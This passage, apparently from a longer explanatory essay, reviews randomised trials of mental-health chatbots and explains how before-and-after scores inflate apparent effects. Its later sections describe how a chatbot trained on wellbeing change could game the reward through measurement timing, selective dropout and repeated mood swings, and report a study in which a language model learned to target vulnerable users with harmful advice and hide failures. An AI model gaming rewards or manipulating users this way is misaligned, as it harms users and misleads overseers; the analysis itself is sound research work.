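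## Randomised trials of chatbots: how much improvement remains

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot speeds up or slows its users' recovery. Since 2025, researchers have published several trials of chatbots that run on large language models. In most of them, the chatbot group ended up better off than the control group, but the control group's improvement ranged from none to as much as the chatbot group's.

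In the invented PHQ-9 pool, regression to the mean alone lowers the average score of people who score 10 or more from 14.8 to 12.9 in four weeks. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns some of these people to a chatbot that lowers scores by a further 2 points. The chatbot group ends at 10.9 and the other group at 12.9, so the difference between them equals the chatbot's effect. If the cut-off were 15, both groups would lose 3.3 points to regression and the difference would still be 2. The researcher can therefore estimate the effect without knowing the retest correlation or the average score of people who never downloaded the app. Natural recovery cancels out in the same way.

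This cancellation holds only on average. With about 105 people in each group and a standard deviation of 6 points in individual changes, the groups' average changes would differ by more than a point nearly a quarter of the time, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Randomisation also can't remove the effect of expectation, because people know whether they got the chatbot or were put on a waiting list. In *Efficacy of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Intervention for Adults With Anxiety and Depression*, a trial of a programme from the meditation app Headspace, researchers told people on the waiting list to keep to their normal routines and promised them full access when the study ended. Furukawa's worry that waiting keeps people from improving applies to instructions like these.

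A well-known trial outside mental health found no improvement beyond that seen in the control group. The Camden Coalition, a charity in New Jersey, sends nurses and social workers to help people who are repeatedly admitted to hospital, and it enrols them when their recent hospital use is especially high. The economist Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care and published the results in 2020. A before-and-after comparison suggested that the programme cut admissions by 38 percentage points, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted.

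### Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States, using a language model trained further on expert-reviewed mental-health conversations. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Like Ash's makers, they recruited participants through adverts on Meta. They randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The chatbot group got daily prompts to use Therabot for four weeks and could carry on using it after the prompts stopped.

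*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a post on the mental-health research blog The Mental Elf, reports how PHQ-9 scores changed in a trial of Therabot. Scores in the Therabot group fell by 6.13 points in four weeks and 7.93 in eight, while those in the waiting-list group fell by 2.63 and 4.22. The waiting-list group's fall was therefore 43% as large as the Therabot group's after four weeks and 53% as large after eight. The difference between the groups was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight.

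Almost all of that difference appeared in the first four weeks. In the next four weeks, the chatbot group improved by another 1.8 points and the waiting-list group by 1.6. Without a control group, the later gain would have looked like a benefit that kept growing after the prompts stopped.

News coverage reported a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, which is a before-and-after change in the chatbot group. If the 51% refers to the eight-week fall of 7.93 points, the group started at about 15.5, and the waiting list's fall from the same starting score would be about 27%. In Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the trial "consisted of 106 people", which is the size of the chatbot group alone.

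The published standard deviations also roughly indicate how many people improved by the clinically relevant 5 points. If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 69% of the chatbot group and 45% of the waiting list had done so by week 8. So of every 69 Therabot users who improved that much, about 45 would probably have done so without it.

The paper on the later trial of an app called Mindsurf cites an effect of 1.5 points on the PHQ-9 for Therabot, much smaller than the 3.5 and 3.7 points that follow from the figures in the Mental Elf. The citation dates the Therabot trial to 2024, a year before publication, so the smaller number may come from an earlier version of the results. It could also be an error.

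Even 3.5 points may overstate the chatbot's own effect, because participants knew which group they were in and the chatbot group also had human supervision. Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. About 27% of participants were already in some other treatment, though random assignment should have spread them across both groups. Still, the gap is large for hope and attention alone to explain, and the chatbot group also did clearly better on anxiety (*d* = 0.84 at four weeks) and on worries about weight (*d* = 0.82).

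The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial may also be the best available substitute for the control group that the Ash pilot lacked, because both studies recruited participants in the same way. Its scores fell 2.6 points in four weeks, compared with about 3.9 points among Ash users. The two groups differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of the fall in Ash users' scores would have happened without the chatbot.

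### Mindsurf and the slow improvement of its control group

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, ran a much larger trial of Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. They advertised a study of emotional wellbeing on Facebook and Instagram, without mentioning an app, and enrolled 1,964 Mexican women who showed at least mild distress on a four-question screening form. Half got free access to the app immediately and the other half after six months.

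Across surveys at one, two and six months, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing, and 1.6 points lower on the PHQ-8. Angelucci and colleagues compared everyone in their randomly assigned groups, including the 13% of the app group who never downloaded the app. This keeps the groups comparable, whereas the Ash pilot analysed only people who had answered at least one follow-up.

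The control group's change in depression can't be calculated, because the women didn't fill in the PHQ-8 before the trial, but they did rate their wellbeing and stress. On the WHO-5, a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the control group's average rose from 31.2 to 38.2 in six months. On the PSS-4, a stress scale from 0 to 16, it fell from 10.0 to 8.6. Access to the app raised wellbeing by a further 4.6 points and lowered stress by a further 0.44. Adding these effects to the control group's changes gives an estimate of the app group's total improvement. By that estimate, the control group improved 60% as much as the app group in wellbeing and 76% as much in stress.

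After one month, the control group's wellbeing had improved a third as much as the Mindsurf group's. The app's effect came early and then stayed about the same or shrank a little, while women in the control group kept improving slowly. A single-arm study of the app would therefore have shown a larger apparent benefit the longer it ran, even though the app's effect wasn't growing.

The share of women in the app group who opened the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% by week 26, and total use averaged about four hours. After three months, the researchers extended access for a random half of the app group. These women used the app for 68 minutes more than the others and did no better on any measure of mental health. Angelucci and colleagues think that people learned useful habits early and kept them, and the app group did report more breathing exercises, journaling and regular sleep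 routines. Such habits could explain why the gap between the groups lasted, but they aren't needed to explain why the app group's scores kept improving after most women had stopped using the app, because the control group's scores kept improving too.

A control group also allows a fair test of whether an app helps the worst-off most, because regression to the mean makes this appear true in any single-arm study. Angelucci and colleagues found that, compared with controls who began with similar distress, the app lowered PHQ-8 scores by 1.1 points for women who started with mild distress, 2.6 for moderate and 1.4 for severe. But in their more flexible analysis, which used a broader measure of starting mental health, the women who started worst gained most, so the question remains open.

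Access to the app also led more people to see a therapist. In an average month, 15% of the control group saw one, and access to the app raised this by about 5 percentage points. Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of this extra therapy, and shouldn't, because the app caused it. The researchers estimate that therapy explains at most 5% of the app's effect on mental health.

The researchers also checked whether women with the app were giving the answers they thought were wanted. Telling a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis didn't make the effects larger, and the effects weren't larger among women more inclined to give socially desirable answers. The app group also slept about ten minutes longer, according to the times they reported going to bed and getting up, which they seem unlikely to have exaggerated out of gratitude. These checks make it unlikely that grateful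 answers explain the whole effect. They can't rule out that women felt better because they expected the app to help, since that improvement would be real and would show up in their sleep too.

### When the control group gets worse

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, tested Kai, a chatbot that draws on several kinds of therapy, in 995 distressed university students in Israel. They randomly assigned the students to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the Kai group had improved by 1.99 points more than the waiting-list group on the PHQ-9 and 2.15 points more on the GAD-7. According to a 2026 article on the medical news site ConsultantLive, Shoshani is a professor and also chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

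*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same trial, with 977 students, and gives the averages for each group. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 7.64 to 6.72 among students given Kai, a small improvement, and rose from 7.91 to 8.90 on the waiting list. More than half of the difference therefore came from the control group getting worse, as in the Mika trial of cancer patients, so a single-arm study of Kai would have shown less than half of the effect that the trial found.

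It isn't clear why students on the waiting list got worse. The entry threshold excluded only 12 people, so it can't have selected many unusually high scores, and the students' average was in the mild range. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included a short war between Israel and Iran in June. Anxiety also rose in the therapy group, by almost exactly as much as on the waiting list, which fits a shared source of stress. Disappointment at being made to wait wouldn't explain the rise in the therapy group. If shared stress is the reason, Kai may have protected students during a bad period, and its effect might be different in a calm one.

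The same trial also shows how misleading a recovery rate can be without a control group. Among students who started above a cut-off for symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 58% of those with Kai had dropped below it by the end of the 12 weeks, but so had 54% of those on the waiting list, and the groups' average scores didn't differ. For anxiety, 57% of students with Kai dropped below the cut-off, compared with only 7% of the waiting list.

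Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, also found no improvement in their control group. They used online adverts, emails and a general wellbeing app to recruit adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment, and analysed data from 147 of them. Over three weeks, one group used ChatMind, a chatbot that offers structured, solution-focused therapy, and a second talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The control group only answered questionnaires, and its PHQ-9 scores rose by 0.64, which could be chance. These volunteers weren't looking for treatment, so regression to the mean was probably small.

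ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than that group, a difference of *d* = 0.47. The result is fragile because it was barely statistically significant and a second depression scale showed no clear effect. Kuta and colleagues' text implies that 92 of the 147 people completed the final questionnaire, but their table implies 71. Either way, a large share dropped out.

### Comparisons with something other than waiting

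ChatGPT users in that trial did about as well as ChatMind users, improving by 2.47 points more than the questionnaire group. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points, but the uncertainty is more than 2 points in either direction, so the trial can't show that they are equally good. Kuta and colleagues had told the questionnaire group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, which made the comparison clean. But many people now turn to a general chatbot when they feel low. If Ruth would have used ChatGPT instead of a company's specialised chatbot, her outcome without the company's product includes any effect ChatGPT would have had.

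A trial of Limbic Care, a therapy app with a generative chatbot, gave 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores either the app or a PDF workbook with the same exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Despite this greater use, both groups' symptoms had improved by similar amounts on average after six weeks. In a single-arm study, the app group's improvement would have been credited to the chatbot.

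The Limbic Care researchers also report that people who used the app's personalised features had larger falls in anxiety than people who used the standard materials. The researchers randomised who got the app, but users chose whether to try its personalised features, so this comparison isn't randomised and has the same weakness as the figures for heavy users of Ash.

Researchers can lose the benefit of a control group by testing each group's change separately. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists for Eating Disorder Treatment*, depression scores fell by *d* = 0.35 in the chatbot group, which was statistically significant, and by 0.16 in the control group, which was not. The two falls did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot reduced depression. Senn's criticism of comparing each group with its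 own baseline applies to this result. The change in anxiety did differ significantly between the groups.

The table lists the trials that report enough data to separate the chatbot group's change from the control group's. For Mindsurf and ChatMind, the chatbot group's change is estimated by adding the trial's reported effect to the control group's change. Lower scores are better on every scale except the WHO-5.

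| Chatbot and time | Scale | Change with chatbot | Change in control group | Difference | Control group's improvement as a share of the chatbot group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | PHQ-9 | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 | 43% |
| Therabot, 8 weeks | PHQ-9 | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 | 53% |
| Mindsurf, 1 month | WHO-5 | +8.2 | +2.7 | +5.5 | 33% |
| Mindsurf, 6 months | WHO-5 | +11.6 | +7.0 | +4.6 | 60% |
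| Mindsurf, 6 months | PSS-4 | −1.86 | −1.42 | −0.44 | 76% |
| Kai, 12 weeks | PHQ-9 | −0.92 | +0.99 | −1.91 | none |
| Kai, 12 weeks | GAD-7 | −0.91 | +1.16 | −2.07 | none |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | PHQ-9 | −2.03 | +0.64 | −2.67 | none |
| ChatGPT, 3 weeks | PHQ-9 | −1.83 | +0.64 | −2.47 | none |

The chatbot group's change is a poor guide to the difference between the chatbot and control groups. Kai's users improved by less than a point on the PHQ-9 and Therabot's by nearly 8, yet Kai's effect was about half of Therabot's. Subtracting a fixed percentage from the before-and-after results would not have given the right effect for all of these trials, because the share in the last column depends on who signed up, how long the study lasted and what else was going on.

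### Pooled results

Chance can inflate the result of a single trial, so reviewers combine trials. Linardon and colleagues, in a 2024 meta-analysis of 176 randomised trials of mental-health apps, found an average advantage over control groups of *g* = 0.28 for depression. Most of those apps had no generative chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a meta-analysis, reports an advantage of 0.40 for depression (plausible range 0.17 to 0.62), based on ten studies with 1,301 participants. For anxiety, the average across eight studies was 0.03, effectively zero. Newer chatbots may do better on anxiety, since Therabot and Kai both reduced it in their trials, though both trials compared them with people on a waiting list.

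On the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, an advantage of 0.28 to 0.40 is roughly 1.5 to 2 points. The control groups that Tong and colleagues collected improved by 0.36 within eight weeks. If those figures carry over to chatbot users, about half of the improvement users see in the first two months would have happened anyway. This is close to the result of Therabot's trial, but it's a rough average over very different trials.

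*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reviews both randomised trials and single-arm studies. In a randomised trial, Woebot, an earlier chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced depression by *d* = 0.44 more than a self-help e-book over two weeks. A single-arm study of a mindfulness chatbot reported *d* = 1.53 for depression and 1.95 for stress. The two chatbots differ, but the missing comparison group is a likelier explanation for the larger effects, because no evidence from randomised trials suggests that teaching mindfulness is three times as effective as teaching cognitive behavioural therapy.

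Woebot's trial found no difference in anxiety, and *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the same pattern across 14 studies, with consistent short-term improvement in depression and mixed results for anxiety. Chance and regression to the mean can't easily explain the improvement in depression, because it has appeared with different chatbots, in different countries, and in comparisons with both waiting lists and reading material.

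The size of the effect is less certain, partly because the pooled figures mix different comparisons. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion among university students*, criticise earlier reviews for combining trials with different kinds of control group. A chatbot that beats a waiting list by 0.4 may do no better than a good workbook, as Limbic Care's trial suggests. Most of the trials are also small and short. Angelucci and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of AI-based products in which the median study had 148 participants and lasted four weeks. Few trials have tested generative chatbots, and Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for young people included only three studies of them.

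Mindsurf's trial is the strongest evidence that a chatbot app can produce a lasting benefit, because it was large, ran for six months and kept 82% of its participants to the end. Before the results came out, economists and mental-health experts predicted an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks, less than half of what the trial found. After six months with access to the app, the women in the trial still had an average PHQ-8 score of nearly 10, just under the cut-off for moderate symptoms.

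## What happens when before-and-after change becomes a training reward

A chatbot trained on its users' before-and-after change has no control group like those in the trials, so its reward includes improvement that would have happened anyway. If training can change only the chatbot's replies, this mostly just slows learning. But a system that can also influence who answers the questionnaires, or when, can earn reward without helping anyone.

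### The three parts of the reward

The split below is a derivation from the regression formula, not a published result. The examples that use it are calculations about the invented PHQ-9 pool, with an average of 10 and a four-week retest correlation of 0.6. Call a person's first score x, and let the reward be her first score minus her follow-up score, so that improvement counts as positive. Then:

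reward = effect + (1 − ρ)(x − μ) + noise

The effect is the difference between the score she would have reported without treatment and the score she does report. The middle term is the fall the formula predicts for an untreated person who starts at x. This simple version leaves out natural recovery, which would make the term larger for people whose episodes tend to end soon, but it is enough to show what goes wrong. The noise is anything else that made her score higher or lower than expected, such as a new job or a careless tick on the form.

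Ruth's score fell from 16 to 11, which gives a reward of 5. Expected recovery accounts for 2.4 of those points. The other 2.6 could be the chatbot's effect or ordinary chance variation over the month, because the follow-up scores of untreated people who start at 16 have a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

### When recovery does no harm

Suppose Ruth scored 16 on her first questionnaire, and the chatbot can either suggest a sleep exercise or ask about the friends she has stopped answering. Her expected recovery is 2.4 points whichever it chooses, because her first score is the same. If the exercise truly helps by 1 point and the question doesn't help, the expected rewards are 3.4 and 2.4, and the difference between them equals the exercise's true advantage.

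By the same reasoning, a policy's average reward is its average effect plus a constant, as long as the same people get measured with the same starting scores whatever the policy does. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward replies more likely, but the probabilities of all possible replies to Ruth always add up to 1. A bonus that comes with every reply therefore doesn't change those probabilities on average.

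The remaining problem is noise. Among people admitted with scores of 10 or more, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 5 points. A developer who randomly assigns users to two versions that truly differ by 1 point would need about 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The recovery term adds very little of this noise. Starting scores account for only about 8% of the variation in how much people change, and the rest can't be predicted from the first questionnaire.

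With fewer people, a learning system will reward styles that scored well by chance. If a developer tries 20 equally ineffective conversational styles on 50 people each, chance alone will put the top-scoring one about 1.3 points above the average. If the developer adopts that style, its advantage will vanish with the next batch of users. This is regression to the mean among styles instead of people.

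### Versions with different users

Regression to the mean adds different amounts to two versions' rewards when their users start with different average scores. Suppose a company launches version A in spring, when new users score 12 on average, and version B in November, when they score 18. Version A lowers scores by a true 1.0 point and version B has no effect. If users are expected to recover 40% of the way to a mean of 10 without any help, A's users recover by 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, which brings their average reward to 1.8. B's users recover by 0.4 × 8, for an average reward of 3.2. If the company keeps the version with the higher reward, it will keep B, even though only A works.

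For A to win, its true effect would have to exceed 2.4 points, but the advantage of chatbots in the pooled trials is roughly 1.5 to 2 points on this scale. A good chatbot would therefore normally lose this comparison. Launch dates are only one source of this problem. In the old logs a company learns from, one set of instructions may have run mostly at night, or mostly in a country where people download the app only when they are desperate.

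Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but a version can still change who is left at the end. For example, a neutral version and an irritating one could both have no effect on symptoms and start with the same mixture of users, half scoring 12 and half scoring 18. If everyone completes the follow-up, the average reward is 2.0 for both versions. If the irritating version drives away half of the milder users, its average rises to 2.4, because more of the remaining users started at 18, and higher scores fall more through regression to the mean.

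The bias is larger if people drop out because they feel worse. Untreated people who start at 16 improve by 2.4 points on average. If everyone whose score had risen declined to answer, the average improvement among the rest would be 4.8 points, close to the 5 that clinicians regard as relevant. A system could encourage this selective dropout without anyone intending it, for example by asking for the second rating only after conversations that ended warmly. Users of the Yuna coaching app skipped the second rating in three-quarters of sessions, so a policy has many opportunities to influence which sessions count.

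### A reward predictor that learns the wrong lesson

Follow-up scores arrive weeks after a conversation, and many users never supply one. A developer could train a reward predictor, a second model that learns from the conversations with follow-up scores and estimates the reward for the rest. The chatbot would then train on these estimates.

Suppose a chatbot talks to equal numbers of people who start at 18 and people who start at 12. It uses a soothing style in 70% of conversations with the first group and 30% with the second, and a brisk, practical style in the rest. Neither style has any effect. Scores will still improve by an average of 2.5 points after soothing conversations and 1.5 after practical ones, so a predictor given only the replies will rate soothing ones a point higher. It would still rate them higher if the practical style truly lowered scores by half a point, because the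 averages would then be 2.5 and 2.0. A chatbot trained on these estimates would drift towards soothing everybody, including people with a mild problem and a practical question.

Once every conversation is soothing, the mistake is harder to find, because the average improvement of 2.0 points looks respectable and there are no practical conversations left to compare it with.

Giving the predictor the first score fixes this example, because people with the same score earn the same reward under either style. It helps less when the score misses part of what predicts recovery, such as a recent breakup. If the chatbot responds to the breakup with sympathy and the worst of the distress passes within a month, the predictor attributes the improvement to sympathy.

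Developers who skip the predictor can run into the same problem if they train the chatbot to imitate conversations that preceded an improvement of 5 points or more. Even if the chatbot had no effect, about 35% of people who start at 18 would improve that much, compared with 19% of those who start at 12. The training data would therefore over-represent whatever the chatbot says to people having a terrible week.

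### Choosing the moment to measure

The harmless case also requires the first score to be recorded before the system does anything. But many apps take new readings throughout, and the chatbot itself may ask for them.

In the gradual-return model, someone who starts 6 points worse than usual improves by 3.5 points in four weeks without help. A system that could choose when to send the first questionnaire would be rewarded for that improvement if it chose the moment right after a despairing message. With a fixed date, the average improvement without help would be zero. The 3.5-point gain is about twice the effect that trials find for a typical chatbot. Training can produce this behavior without anything like an intention to cheat, because the system only has to vary the timing and have the timings that led to higher rewards reinforced.

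Wording can also raise the first score. A gloomy introduction to the form could tip the four answers Ruth was unsure about towards the worse option, and the extra 4 points would turn into reward if the follow-up form had a neutral introduction. Some of this influence would be good practice, because people who trust a chatbot may answer more frankly, and frank answers are often worse. But the reward is the same whether the chatbot earned frank answers or biased them. If Ruth admits only in week four how badly she has been sleeping, her follow-up score goes up and the reward falls.

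The timing of the final measurement matters as much as the timing of the first. Slingshot co-founder Neil Parikh says in Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* that Ash ends a session after it judges that the user has made a certain amount of progress. He presents this as a way to stop the app from becoming a companion, which seems a sensible aim. But if a system that can end sessions were also rewarded for the change in mood during each one, it could raise its score by stopping when the user's mood was highest, even if users felt no better an hour later.

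### Ten conversations and a bicycle

When an app asks for a rating before and after every conversation, the change between the two is an obvious training reward. Suppose Ruth's mood, on a scale of 0 to 10 where higher is better, rises from 4 to 6 in each of ten conversations and falls back to 4 after each. The total reward is 20, twice the largest improvement possible on the scale, even though Ruth ends where she began. If a chatbot permanently raised her mood to 6 in one conversation and she then deleted the app, the total reward would be 2.

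Yuna's records partly fit this pattern, since most of the gain in a session had worn off by the next one. Ten average rated sessions would earn a total mood reward of 0.9, nearly the full 0-to-1 mood scale, while the lasting gain would be about 0.002.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Reaching a distant goal by trial and error takes very long, so they gave the agent an extra reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the bonus while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

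Extra rewards of this kind are called shaping rewards, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to make them safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explains their result with a simplified track. Four positions lead to a goal, each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth indefinitely, and eventually score more than it would by reaching the goal.

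The remedy is to give every position a value, which Ng, Harada and Russell called its potential, and to set the bonus for each move to the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. On the track, potential rises by 3 with each position, so a step back now loses an extra 3 points. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Over a longer ride, the agent gains the potential of each position on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the total bonus depends only on the first and last positions. Since the agent can't choose its first position and every ride ends at the goal, the bonus can't change which way of riding is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the proof by identifying all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

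Mood can serve as the potential. Rewarding each conversation for its own change gives the chatbot credit for the rise from 4 to 6 and no penalty for the fall that follows, just as the bicycle agent received no penalty for riding away from its goal. If the reward also counted the falls, the total for Ruth's ten conversations would be 20 − 20, or zero. The total would always equal her last mood minus her first, which still includes recovery if she took the first reading in a bad week.

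Even a reward that subtracts points when mood falls can slightly favor mood swings, because reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards a little less than earlier ones. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, a rise in mood from 4 to 6 followed by a fall back to 4 earns 2 − 1.8, a net reward of 0.2 for the cycle. The formula of Ng, Harada and Russell prevents this by multiplying the new mood score by 0.9 before subtracting the old one. The rise then earns 0.9 × 6 − 4, or 1.4, and the fall earns 0.9 × 4 − 6, or −2.4, which counts as −2.16 because it comes one step later. The total is −0.76, the same as for a person whose mood stays at 4 for both steps.

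### Systems that learned from changes in stress and mood

Researchers have already built systems whose reward is a person's change in self-rated stress. In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping*, Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi (2024) ran a WhatsApp chatbot for 29 parents of young children over four weeks. The chatbot suggested exercises of up to a minute, such as breathing or reframing a worry. Parents rated their stress from 1 to 7 just before the exercise and again 10 minutes later. A learning algorithm named PCAR used the drop in stress as its reward for choosing the next exercise.

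During the study's first two weeks, a control group of seven parents rated their stress twice without doing an exercise in between, and their stress rose by 0.14 points on average. Parents who got randomly chosen exercises had an average drop of 0.38 points. So the exercises seem to have had an effect, and the recovery term was about zero. A recovery term near zero is what one would expect when the system, rather than the person in distress, chooses the moment. The system used phone sensors to predict when a parent would agree to an interruption. Parents could also have started sessions themselves, but none did.

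The evidence that learning improved the choice of exercise is weaker. In the second fortnight, PCAR's exercises earned 0.57 to 0.64 on average and random ones earned 0.39 to 0.42, but one end of each range comes from the seven former control participants, who were split between the two methods. Ben Yehuda and colleagues call PCAR superior, though they found no significant difference between PCAR and random exercises in the first fortnight.

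PCAR's design limits some of the failures described above. A separate model chose when to send exercises, and it learned from whether parents said the moment suited them, with no reward for reaching them when they were most stressed. The system also sent no more than three exercises a day. But it did not guard against missing answers, and only 566 of the 1,207 sessions it started produced both ratings. Control participants accepted 77% of the prompts, while those given random exercises accepted 49%, so the two groups may have been rating different kinds of moments.

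PCAR's reward also repeats, as Ruth's ten conversations did. Participants averaged about 22 sessions each. At 0.4 points per exercise, the drops from 22 exercises would add up to nearly 9 points, but no one's stress can fall by more than 6 points on this scale. Much of each drop must have worn off before the next exercise.

*PopTherapy* (Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier system that turned popular web apps into stress exercises and learned over four weeks which exercises suited which person at which time. By the end, its users reported fewer symptoms related to depression. Ben Yehuda and colleagues say that earlier recommenders of this kind tended to settle on the same few exercises, which then worked less well. This would happen if a system relied too heavily on a few chance recoveries early on, but also if it found the best exercise and didn't allow for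 boredom. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) describes a recommender for socially anxious people that learned entirely from past records, with a reward built from their own reports. The paper acknowledges that such records limit any conclusion about cause. People may have chosen different ways of coping on bad days than on mild ones, so their choice of method could already have been related to how much they were expected to recover.

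The clearest commercial example is Mobio Interactive, a Singapore company whose app offers recorded sessions of meditation, cognitive behavioural therapy and similar methods. In *Scalable Precision Psychiatry With an Objective Measure of Psychological Stress*, Wang, Farb and Saab (2025) trained the company's recommendation algorithm on the records of 67 heavy users, each with at least 28 sessions. The algorithm subtracts the reading before each session from the reading after it and treats the difference as the session's efficacy for that person. Wang and Saab work for Mobio.

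The algorithm credits the change in each session to that session's mood and intention labels. If someone plays panic recordings only when she is panicking, the algorithm will credit panic labels with large improvements, partly because panic subsides on its own. It then adds up each label's scores over all sessions, so a kind of session that she plays ten times for half a point each outranks one that she plays twice for 2 points each. This could help explain why the algorithm's recommendations over-represented sessions that users had already chosen.

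Wang and colleagues trained the algorithm separately on self-rated stress, self-rated mood, and a software estimate of stress from a 30-second video of the user's face. Only the version trained on the video estimate chose sessions that beat the users' own choices by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that objective data work better. But changes in the video estimate had almost no correlation with changes in what people reported (below 0.03), while the two self-reports correlated moderately with each other (0.53). The video estimate may reflect something that people can't report, or it may measure something other than how they feel. An objective measure can also regress to the mean, since a video taken at a tense moment will tend to be followed by a calmer one.

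*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) trained a robot wellbeing coach without using a before-and-after questionnaire as the reward. The robot was rewarded for how positive a person's face looked compared with her own baseline expression, and for how long she spoke. After each answer, the learned policy chose whether to summarise, ask a follow-up question or ask for a new story, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences. Having only three options leaves little scope for manipulation, but a reward for speaking time would still favour whichever question produced the longest answers, whether or not the answers were happy. The wellbeing of the 17 participants improved during a four-week trial at a technology company, but they all had the adaptive robot, so without a comparison group the improvement may not be due to the robot.

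### What simulated users taught a chatbot

These systems choose from a fixed list, but a chatbot that writes its own replies can learn much stranger behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users approved or disapproved of its replies, and training made the approved kind more likely.

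In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them. The model at first gave almost entirely harmless advice, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them and sometimes offering tips. Williams and colleagues then made the setting more realistic, so that only 2% of users rewarded bad advice and the rest approved of good advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from background information about each user, and it encouraged them while behaving properly with everyone else. In the main version of the experiment, that information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those descriptions.

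These results come from rewarding approval, so they don't carry over directly to a reward based on improvement. In a second setting, which comes closer, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it works like an outcome reward measured too early. If mood were rated an hour after a conversation, advice to have a drink would score higher than advice to apologise to a friend. A PHQ-9 score taken four weeks later would be less prone to this error, though some bad habits feel good for longer than a month.

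Rewarding each conversation would probably single out a different group, people whose moods swing widely. Their moods offer more total improvement to reward than those of people who are steadily low or steadily fine, so a policy with access to their histories would earn the most reward by keeping them coming back. This is a prediction from the arithmetic that the experiments by Williams and colleagues didn't test.

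Attempts to prevent the harm were only partly successful. Mixing in safety training did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but when the chatbot's task was to book tickets, it stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

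Williams and colleagues didn't study real people, and their conversations lasted only one or two turns. They tried optimising over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get noticeably worse. So we can't use their work to predict what a month-long reward would do. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual questions and code.

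### Whether developers train chatbots on wellbeing

Mobio has published an algorithm that learns from changes in its users' stress and mood, but it ranks recordings and doesn't hold conversations. Public statements about chatbots that write their own replies are vaguer. According to Tech Brew, Ash uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to keep improving "based on user interactions", and its developer, Slingshot, has mentioned longer-term signals. Neither description identifies change in wellbeing as the reward. The human feedback could be a thumbs-up, a clinician's judgement of a reply or a questionnaire score, and each would make the chatbot prone to different mistakes.

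## Ways to separate the system's effect from recovery

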